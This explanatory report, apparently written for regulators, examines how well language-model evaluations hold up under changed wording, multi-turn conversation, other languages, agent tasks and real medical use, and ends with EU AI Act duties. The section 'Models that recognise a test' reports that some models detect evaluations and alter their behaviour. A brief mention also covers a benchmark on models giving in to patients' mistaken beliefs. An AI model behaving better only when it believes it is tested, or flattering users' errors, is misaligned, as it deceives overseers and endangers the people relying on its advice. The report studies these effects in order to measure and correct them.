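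Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the probability method ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model instead checked whether the full replies matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

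This is strong evidence that the largest figures from 2023 exaggerate the problem. The comparison changed both the scoring method and the form of the answers, because the models wrote free replies instead of having their options ranked. But on mathematics problems, where both methods scored written replies, software that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Careful scoring therefore seems to matter more than whether a language model does the scoring.

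The objection is weaker for individual answers. Human annotators checked the model's answers to 50 questions from each of the six sets under all 12 templates. The model was right under every template or wrong under every template for only 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, whether a person asking the question got a correct answer depended on the template. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the consistent share was only 52%. An average score can hide such changes, because it stays the same if ten questions in a hundred go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right.

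Rigid scoring can also be the right choice. If an insurer's software reads only the first letter of a reply, a correct answer in an unexpected form still leads to a wrong decision. A regulator should ask for scoring that matches how the product uses the model's answers.

### Typing errors, padding and added text

Hua and colleagues varied the template but not the question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also changed the question by adding typing errors, splitting or merging words, putting stray characters around the prompt, inserting irrelevant or redundant text, and paraphrasing. An automated judge checked samples of the altered questions, and three human experts also checked samples of the riskiest changes. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question still contained everything needed to answer it.

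The table gives results for four of the models. Each number is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original questions to the worst variant in the group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
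| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude and GPT-5, both released in 2025, handled stray characters and added text much better than the small Llama model did, but were not much better with typing errors. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in its usual settings. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude's average loss under three kinds of word-level change, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

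Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether a model finds certain questions hard or certain wordings hard. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Romanou and colleagues split its variance into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\text{Var}_{\text{questions}}\big(\text{E}[Y\mid \text{question}]\big)}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{\text{E}_{\text{questions}}\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid \text{question})\big]}_{\text{wording}}$$

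Suppose two models each answer 80% of prompts correctly across five wordings of every question. Model A gets the same 80% of questions right in every wording. Model B gets each question right in four wordings and wrong in one. The variance in correctness is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models, but all of it comes from question difficulty for A and from wording for B. Users can learn which questions A gets wrong and avoid them, but B can fail on any question.

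In Brittlebench, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the freely downloadable models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not tell an answer that changed by chance from one that changed because of a typing error. Picking the worst variant in each group also selects partly for bad luck, which slightly inflates the figures in the table.

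### Instructions spread over several messages

People often leave out details at first and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects accuracy, using 600 instructions for six tasks, including writing code, querying databases and solving word problems. They split each instruction into pieces, and a language model playing the user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the first message asks only how long a boy will need to make his snowballs, and later messages give his speed, his target and how fast the snowballs melt.

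The researchers tested 15 models, running each instruction ten times in each setting. Scores were on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93 to 46. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list. The models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the loss.

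Across repeated runs, the models were much less predictable in conversation than with single messages. A model's score in its best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points for the same instruction. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words, did not solve this. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's gap was 3 points with single messages but still around 30 in conversation.

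Models often proposed a full answer before they had all the information, then kept relying on their early assumptions. Restating all the information in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59 to 77, compared with the 93 it scored when given the full instruction at the start.

Few real users reveal exactly one fact per message, so the 39% can't be taken as an estimate of everyday losses. But in a smaller test with two OpenAI models, splitting the instruction over just two messages also caused the problem. The simulation also made the task easier in one respect, because the model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

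*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 627 instructions. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points in conversation and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The newer models are less sensitive, but Luna's loss is still about 70% of GPT-4o's. Grok had the highest score with full instructions but not the smallest loss, so a ranking based on single questions would not have identified the steadiest model.

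Li and colleagues tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss by replaying the conversations with each of those replies replaced by "Acknowledged". Of 595 failures on tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% became successes. But 15% of 1,329 successes became failures, and scores for code got worse, perhaps because the model could no longer build on its earlier drafts. The average gain was 2.7 points, a small part of the total loss. Some of these changes were probably random. When the researchers repeated 60 replays that had shown large effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

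In 264 conversations, replacing the earlier replies with one word raised the score by 6.9 points, and replacing them with filler of the same length raised it by 6.8. The improvement therefore came from removing the replies' content, not from shortening the conversation. These conversations were fairly short, so the result may not hold for prompts of several hundred pages. For long inputs, Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's use of a fact depends strongly on where the fact appears and how relevant the surrounding text is.

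Giving the model access to documents doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up information before answering, and every search method did worse on average when the question arrived in pieces. Part of the loss came from the search, because a question in pieces retrieves different documents. Results vary widely between models. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants still use the right evidence from a user's history as the conversation changes. Performance fell by 3.4% for GPT-5, 11.8% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and at least 43% for the open models. But on real patients' questions in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75 to 59 after the first exchange.

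### The same models in several languages

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises published by their international network: a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. The paper found no later ones, so the published exercises don't cover any model released in 2026.

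Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the language test. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) says the test was meant to find out whether results change with the language. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says it examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including French, Mandarin Chinese, Kiswahili and Telugu. It assesses the models' safeguards, the quality of their refusals and the accuracy of the automated evaluator.

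The automated judge needs to be tested separately because a lower score in one language can have several causes. The model may actually perform worse, the translation may have changed the question, or the judge may grade less accurately in that language. Suppose a model gives acceptable answers 90% of the time in both English and Telugu, but the judge classifies 98% of English answers correctly and only 88% of Telugu ones. The measured rates of acceptable answers will be 88.4% and 80.4%, and the eight-point gap will come entirely from the judge's errors.

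People who speak the language can correct this by checking a sample of the judge's decisions. Let q be the rate that the judge reports, a the share of acceptable answers it accepts, and b the share of unacceptable answers it accepts by mistake. The true rate is

$$p=\frac{q-b}{a-b}=\frac{0.804-0.12}{0.88-0.12}=0.90$$

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes how the agent test handled these problems. Participants translated the English test material into eight languages, using human translators and software, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests, and participants analysed the results in their own languages. Two language models judged the answers, and human annotators checked their verdicts. The team also translated the instructions given to the model and the judges, because a Korean conversation may go differently if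 the background instructions are in English.

### Consistency and robustness in AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses to carry out tasks such as changing a flight booking. Its mistakes can therefore lead to wrong actions, such as issuing an incorrect refund. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that accuracy is not enough to judge such systems. They measure consistency and robustness separately. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions, and robustness is how well it performs when the conditions change.

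For T tasks, with p̂ the share of successful runs on a task, their measure of consistent outcomes is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

Two agents with the same 80% accuracy can differ in consistency. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has a consistency of 1, while one that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a consistency of 0.36. If the second agent's runs are independent, it has a 33% chance of handling the same request correctly five times in a row.

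The study ran each task five times. Five runs can agree by chance, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs, the second agent would score 0.49 on average. Regulators should therefore compare consistency scores only when they come from the same number of runs.

Robustness to rewording compares the accuracy on paraphrased instructions with the original accuracy:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{paraphrased}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\,1\right)$$

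Rabanser and colleagues applied these and ten other measures to 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents did 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. In separate runs, the researchers made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the tools' data.

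Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data but were less dependable when the instructions were reworded. The newest models generally did modestly better on rewording. Consistency remained low in all of them, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that large models vary more from run to run because they can solve a task in more ways. They used only two sets of tasks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, so a particular product could do better or worse. These results, like the smaller losses of GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 in conversation, indicate that models from 2026 are less sensitive to such changes but still sensitive enough to affect users.

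### A protocol for testing sensitivity

A test for a regulator needs to separate the effect of wording from chance and from scoring errors. It could work as follows:

1. Fix a set of questions from the product's intended use, with correct answers, and keep some of them secret.
2. Write several variants of each question and have people confirm that the correct answer is unchanged.
3. Run every variant several times with the settings that the product uses.
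4. Compare the variants question by question.
5. Report the mean, the spread and the worst result, along with the number of questions and runs.

Suppose a model scores 82%, 80%, 79%, 78% and 61% on five formats. The mean is 76% and the spread is 21 points. A provider who tested one format at random would have an 80% chance of reporting a score between 78% and 82% and missing the format that scored 61%. The robustness ratio also obscures much of the problem because it averages the results. If the first format is the original, the other four average 74.5%, so the ratio is 0.91, but accuracy in the worst format is only 74% of the original.

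As with groups of users, the average depends on the mix of prompt formats. If half of all prompts use the worst format and the rest are split evenly among the others, the average is 70.4%.

To find out whether the four-point difference between 82% and 78% is real, the tester should compare the answers to each question. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, of which 70 are right only in the better format and 30 only in the other. McNemar's test, which Sclar and colleagues used for their comparisons of models, ignores the questions on which both formats agree:

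$$z=\frac{70-30}{\sqrt{70+30}}=4$$

A z value above about 2 is significant at the 5% level. If the tester treated the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, z would be only 2.2, because differences in question difficulty would add noise.

Repeated runs show how many answers change by chance. Suppose two runs of the same format disagree on 60 of the 1,000 questions. These changes go in both directions about equally often, so they can't explain a split of 70 to 30. At this level of randomness, five equally good formats with one run each would show a spread of about 1.3 points. With only 50 questions, the spread would be nearly 6 points. A provider should therefore test the worst format again in new runs before anyone draws conclusions from its score.

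The tester should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong in the format that scored 61%. If most are correct answers that the scoring software failed to recognise, the objection of Hua and colleagues applies. The provider can then fix the scoring, or fix the product if the product's own software would make the same mistake.

Five formats may not be enough. If 10% of users write in a way that causes problems, a random sample of five users' formats will miss it 59% of the time. As in the fog trials, a sample of 29 would include it with a probability of 95%. Testing many formats can be cheap. Sclar and colleagues designed a search that tries each format on a few questions, then concentrates on those that look best or worst. With GPT-3.5, it covered 320 formats for less than $10 per task. Laban and Hayashi's simulation of more than 200,000 conversations cost about $5,000. At the same price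 per reply, 1,000 questions in five formats and three languages, with five runs each, would cost less than $2,000. Translation and human checking would probably cost far more.

### What a regulator could require

No test can cover every request that a general-purpose chatbot could receive. Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to require stated limits on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, with evidence that connects the tests to those limits. These limits resemble the operational design domain of a driving system. For example, a benefits office could declare that its assistant answers questions about housing support in English and Polish, through a web form or a chat window. The provider would have to test both languages and both interfaces, and the assistant would refer people who write in another language to staff.

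Providers can also reduce the number of conditions that need testing. A web form that collects all the facts before building the prompt avoids much of the loss from scattered information and gives every prompt the same layout. People will still make typing errors in the form, so the tests have to include them.

The provider should report results for each language and format, how it scored the answers, and how often people agreed with the automated judge in each language. The regulator could set a minimum score for the worst declared condition and, for agents, a minimum consistency. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements the more an agent does without human review. An agent that fails unpredictably on one refund request in ten may still be useful if a clerk approves every refund, but without the clerk, each failure affects a customer.

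These results apply only to the version of the model tested. Many companies send prompts to a model on a provider's computers, and the provider can replace the model or change its hidden instructions without changing the name customers see. Romanou and colleagues tested the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025, and a label like this lets others repeat a test on the same version. A regulator could require providers to label every version, announce changes in advance and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. Each change to the model or its hidden instructions would require a new run of the protocol.

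A customer can check for unannounced model changes by sending the same set of questions, say 200, every week and comparing the answers with those from the original test. If about 12 answers normally switch between right and wrong, the chance of 25 or more switches with an unchanged model is less than one in a thousand. The check can detect a change even if the total number of correct answers stays the same. It will miss a change that affects only other kinds of question, so the provider's duty to announce updates would still be necessary.

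## When test conditions differ from real use

In most of the language model tests described so far, researchers wrote the prompts or had a second language model play the user. The messages were complete, the answers had a fixed form, and nobody acted on the answers. Moving from such a test to everyday use is itself a context change. People may give the model less information than the test prompts contained, or ignore its answers. The model may also respond differently because a prompt looks like a test.

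The best evidence about what people do with AI systems comes from medical chatbots. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

### A randomised trial with 1,298 people

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest user study so far of language models as medical advisers for the public. Researchers at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 people online, chosen to represent the UK's adult population, and gave them scenarios written by doctors. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

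The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest formed a control group that could use any other method, and most used a search engine. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the three models.

The models alone identified the right condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models identified it in less than 35% of cases, and people who used search tools in more than 40%. Science News reports that the models alone chose the right course of action in 56% of cases, while their users did so in about 44%, no better than the control group.

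Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, concludes that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. This is true of naming the condition, but the models chose the right action only slightly more than half the time, even when they were given the complete scenario with no user involved. Choosing the right action also matters more for safety, because a patient who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know the name of the disease.

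The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache can describe details that the scenarios leave out, but may also be frightened or confused. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

### Where the information was lost

For a chatbot to help, the user has to tell it enough, it has to name the right condition, and the user has to accept that answer. Leaving aside people who would have known the answer anyway, the chance of success is

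$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{told enough})\times P(\text{named}\mid\text{told enough})\times P(\text{accepted}\mid\text{named})$$

If the three probabilities are 80%, 80% and 55%, their product is 35%. A model that never made a mistake would raise the middle probability to 100%, but the product only to 44%. A test that gives the model the complete scenario measures only the middle probability, so a developer can improve that score without helping users much.

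The Oxford researchers found losses at all three steps. According to Nature Asia (2026), they read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that models sometimes produced misleading answers. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed. Replies tended to mix good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell them apart. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) adds that the right condition often came up during the conversation but was missing from the participant's final answer.

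Two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could kill a patient with this condition. The messages differed in substance, because only the first mentioned a sudden onset, which is an important warning sign of such a bleed. A doctor who heard the second description would probably have asked how quickly the headache began.

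### Simulated users as a substitute

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. In the Oxford study, neither standard benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the failures that occurred with people. A likely reason is that simulated users communicate more clearly than real ones. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users wrote predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages.

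*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail customer service tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so a regulator could not correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English.

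*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It used 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document. When simulated users were given a profile of a person's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments. That may be good enough for a developer who wants to know which of two versions is better, but a regulator needs to know how often people get the right advice, which correlation doesn't measure. If three products help 35%, 45% and 55% of real users but 65%, 75% and 85% of simulated ones, the correlation is perfect even though every simulated figure is 30 points too high.

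Simulated patients are still common in tests of the newest models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests whether nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, give in to a patient's mistaken beliefs. The same language model plays the patient every time, so differences between the nine models' results can't come from the patient. But if that simulated patient writes more clearly than real patients do, all nine results could be wrong in the same direction.

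### Typing errors and dramatic language

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) examined how a patient's way of writing affects the advice AI models give. The researchers took summaries of cancer patients with a question attached, along with health questions from Reddit, and altered them in nine ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, changed the text to all capitals or all lower case, made the language hesitant or dramatic, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. Four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, answered each message several times. The researchers subtracted the changes in advice that occurred even when a model answered the unaltered message again.

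Across the nine alterations, advice on whether to manage the problem at home changed 7.3 percentage points more often than chance variation would explain. Models switched to recommending home care for patients who clinicians judged needed more than that 4.1 points more often. Dramatic language had the largest effect, at 12.9 and 5.9 points respectively. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the average again did not show the added risk. Women were more often wrongly told not to see a clinician.

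The researchers also tested diagnosis in conversations with simulated patients, where each alteration lowered the models' accuracy by about seven points. The average loss was 7.6 points in conversations of several messages and 7.5 when the model received the whole case at once, which gives little support to the researchers' argument that conversation makes the problem worse. Oddly, swapping the patient's gender lowered accuracy about as much as typing in capitals. A step that all the altered cases went through may explain part of the loss.

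A small Llama model rewrote the messages for four of the nine alterations and classified the models' advice. The researchers checked its work by hand, but a dramatic rewrite can make a patient sound more or less ill, and a doctor might reasonably react to that change too.

### Do newer models close the gap?

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models are better at many tasks, so the results may overstate today's risk. There appears to be no published repeat of the Oxford trial with models from 2026, and the closest evidence is mixed.

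*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google study in which 13,917 people described their own symptoms to a chatbot in the Fitbit app. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five versions. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information, using either set questions from medical training or questions the model chose. These four were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led version. The right diagnosis was among the first five suggestions in about 78% of cases when the chatbot used set questions and 72% when the model chose the questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

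All five versions ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer a leading model by the end of the study. The improvement therefore came from the design of the conversation, which addresses the first step at which the Oxford participants lost information. The accuracy figures don't cover the last step, because they measure the chatbot's list and not what the user concluded from it. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional to compare with the list. Some already had that diagnosis when they started the chat, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms. Breda and colleagues also found the chatbot more accurate than doctors who read the same conversations, but those doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

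A better model doesn't necessarily ask for the information it's missing. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can sort hospitals' reports of safety incidents. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both gave highly accurate verdicts, but GPT-5.5 scored 66.5 on passing ambiguous cases to a person and GPT-5 scored only 7.8. Models with special medical training were among the worst overall. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests of medical AI miss this kind of ability because they begin after someone has already organized the patient's story.

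### A triage test and its answer format

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. They gave it 60 written cases in 16 variants each, and it had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it under-triaged the patient, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

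Those 64 responses came from four cases covering two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the service made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% error rate therefore applies only to the asthma and diabetes cases, not to emergencies in general.

The test's format is also a problem, because the prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask clarifying questions. No real patient would set those limits. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the basic form of the 60 cases. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health. The table shows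 three of the four formats they tested.

| Message | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Natural messages didn't worsen these models' performance when they answered with a letter. The high rate of under-triage appeared when they answered in their own words, as they would for a real user. In every such failure, the model told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no same-day option, so the judges recorded "within 24 to 48 hours". The failures can't simply be dismissed as scoring errors, because "today" could still be too late for a patient who may soon stop breathing. Free text can also reduce under-triage. In a separate experiment with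 an asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers by letter and in all 25 answers in free text.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient, because real users leave out symptoms that the written cases include. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask real users for what is missing. In their emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient should check or report, and a single-message test cannot measure what happens next. Both points are plausible, and only a test in which real people answer the follow-up questions could show which effect is larger.

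This objection doesn't apply to one result from the original study. In one case, a patient described thoughts of taking an overdose, and ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 variants. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case, the message appeared in none. The answer format was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

### Models that recognise a test

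A prompt that demands a letter from A to D looks like an exam, and a model may recognise it as one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A regulator needs to measure these two abilities separately, because a model that recognises every test but behaves the same everywhere does not distort the results.

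To measure how well a model recognizes tests, a tester can collect records of tests and of real use, show them to the model one at a time, and ask how likely each is to come from a test. The AUROC of these ratings shows how well the model separates the two. Both sets of records should cover the same tasks. Otherwise, the model may only be separating them by topic, such as school mathematics and holiday plans. People should rate the same records for comparison, because if they can also easily tell tests from real use, the test material is plainly artificial.

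This method shows what a model can do when asked, but not whether it considers the question unprompted. To find out, testers can read the reasoning that some models write before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. The count is imperfect because a model may respond to signs of a test without writing about them, or mention a possible test without changing its behavior. A new version may also have a higher count only because it writes longer reasoning.

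The effect on a score depends on recognition and behaviour together. Let r_test be the share of test cases that the model takes for tests, and r_use the share of real cases that it mistakes for tests. It behaves correctly with probability a when it believes it is being tested, and with probability b otherwise. If the cases are otherwise alike, the score in the test exceeds the score in use by

$$(r_{\text{test}}-r_{\text{use}})(a-b)$$

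Suppose a model recognises 60% of test cases as tests and mistakes 10% of real cases for tests. It behaves correctly 98% of the time when it believes it is being tested and 90% of the time otherwise. It would then behave correctly in 94.8% of test cases and 90.8% of real cases. The gap is four percentage points, but the error rate rises by more than three quarters, from 5.2% to 9.2%. If the model behaved equally well whether or not it believed it was being tested, there would be no gap, however well it recognised tests.

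Estimates of a and b are unreliable if they come from comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, because the most artificial cases may also be the easiest. A better experiment keeps the task fixed and changes only the signs that it is a test, as NIST changed only the mask. With the probabilities above, testers would need about 130 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a rare failure that rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, they would need about 2,900 of each.

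A difference between two formats does not by itself show that a model recognised a test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues mention test recognition as one possible influence, but their design cannot isolate it. They also say they cannot fully separate a change in what a model recommends from a change in how judges score it.

### What a regulator could require

A score can accurately measure how a product performs in a test and still poorly predict how it performs in use. Evidence on performance in use is scarce. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes only four studies, and none of the tools in them used machine learning.

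A randomised trial with real users gives the most direct evidence about a product that advises the public. The regulator should specify that the trial measures users' final decisions and has a control group. The Oxford study needed its control group to show that people did at least as well with a search engine as with a chatbot. Such trials needn't be huge. A trial needs about 390 people in each group to detect, with 80% power, an increase from 44% to 54% in the share who choose the right action. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports a randomised trial of a medical chatbot, so the method is not confined to one university.

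The time a trial takes is a bigger obstacle than its size. The Oxford study tested leading models from late 2024, but companies had already replaced them by the time it appeared in a journal in February 2026. A regulator could require a full trial for the first version and a smaller one whenever the provider changes the model or how it questions users. Trials also have to use invented scenarios for emergencies, because few volunteers will have a real one during the study and it would be unethical to leave those who do with only a chatbot for help.

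Between trials, providers can test with messages from actual use. This avoids the mistakes people make when they invent realistic messages. When a language model rewrote the 60 triage cases in a patient's voice, a doctor rejected eight because they had changed the content or the urgency. Providers need consent to use real messages and have to remove personal details. They can fully reuse only the opening message of each conversation, because the user's later messages respond to the old model's replies and can't show how the user would have answered a new model.

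Usage records can show how far a test differs from real use. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom checker, from January to August 2025. The records include users' age, sex and symptoms, the number of questions, the recommended level of care, and what users said they would do next. A provider could run a two-sample test by training a classifier to distinguish its test messages from a random sample of real ones. If the classifier can easily tell them apart, the provider should find out what differs, whether or not its own model recognises tests.

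Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 35% for the mildest clear-cut cases, 93% and 77% for the two middle levels, and 48% for emergencies. Its average across the test's mix of cases was 66%. If 50% of real users had the mildest kind of problem, 30% and 18% had problems at the two middle levels, and 2% had an emergency, the average would be 60%. But usage records rarely contain the right answers, so they can't show whether the accuracy at each level holds in real use.

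Finding out how a system behaves in real use requires people to check real conversations. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Verily tested one fixed version of its health assistant on simulated patients, and had doctors review the results, before any real patients used it. As the next step, a regulator could require a supervised first deployment, in which a limited number of people use the product and clinicians review its advice quickly enough to correct it. Because these conversations are real, a model that behaves better when it detects a test would gain no advantage.

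Supervision takes a lot of clinicians' time when the dangerous cases are rare. By the rule from the fog trials, 300 emergencies without a serious error would show that the error rate is below about 1%. If 2% of conversations concern an emergency, clinicians would have to read 15,000 conversations to find 300 emergencies. The doctors in Google's study spent more than 250 hours on 517 cases, about half an hour each, although they did more than check the urgency. At that pace, the review would take around 7,000 hours. Software could reduce the work considerably by picking out conversations that mention warning signs, but clinicians would still need to read a random sample of the rest to look for emergencies it missed.

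## What the EU AI Act requires on robustness

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires several of the tests described so far. Most of its technical rules apply to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys, and AI for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses, the provider does this assessment without an outside examiner.

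The Act's articles don't use the term "distribution shift", but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the Act's term "robustness" to a system's ability to keep performing when data shift or contain noise. Deliberate attacks fall under the Act's separate cybersecurity requirement.

### The duties that bear on shift

| Article | What it requires | Use against shift |
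|---|---|---|
| 9 | Tests before sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed beforehand | The provider can't choose a lenient measure after seeing the results |
| 10 | Data that reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use | Data from one country may not be enough to sell in another |
| 13 | Instructions that state the tested accuracy and robustness, and foreseeable circumstances that could affect them | The buyer learns where the figures may not hold |
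| 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the lifecycle, resilience to errors, and control of feedback loops | The system has to cope with changes in its surroundings |
| 72 | Collection and analysis of performance data for as long as the product is in use | The provider can notice changes after the sale |
| 74 | Access for authorities to documentation and to training, validation and test data | An authority can check the provider's figures |

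Suppose a company uses Spanish employers' records to build software that ranks job applicants, and wants to sell it in Poland. Article 10 would require data that reflect Polish applicants and workplaces. But the article applies only as far as the intended purpose requires, so the company could declare that the software is for Spanish employers. A Polish employer who used it anyway would breach the duty to follow the instructions for use.

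Article 9 lets the provider choose both the metric and the threshold, as long as they suit the intended purpose. Fixing them in advance prevents the provider from choosing them after seeing the results, but it can still pick a definition that favors its system, such as the official definition of sepsis under which Epic's second model scored best. An authority would have to ask why the provider chose that definition.

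Article 15's rule on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after sale. For example, hiring software that learns from employees' later performance gets no data on how rejected applicants would have performed, just as the bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. An early mistake about one group can therefore persist. The provider must reduce this risk as far as possible.

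Article 72 does not specify a statistic for monitoring, so a provider could choose anything from a control chart to a yearly average. Monitoring also depends on customers, who often hold the data that would reveal a decline in performance. Article 74 gives authorities full access to the data sets where their work requires it. They can demand source code only through a reasoned request, after other checks have proved insufficient.

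### Which changes trigger a new assessment

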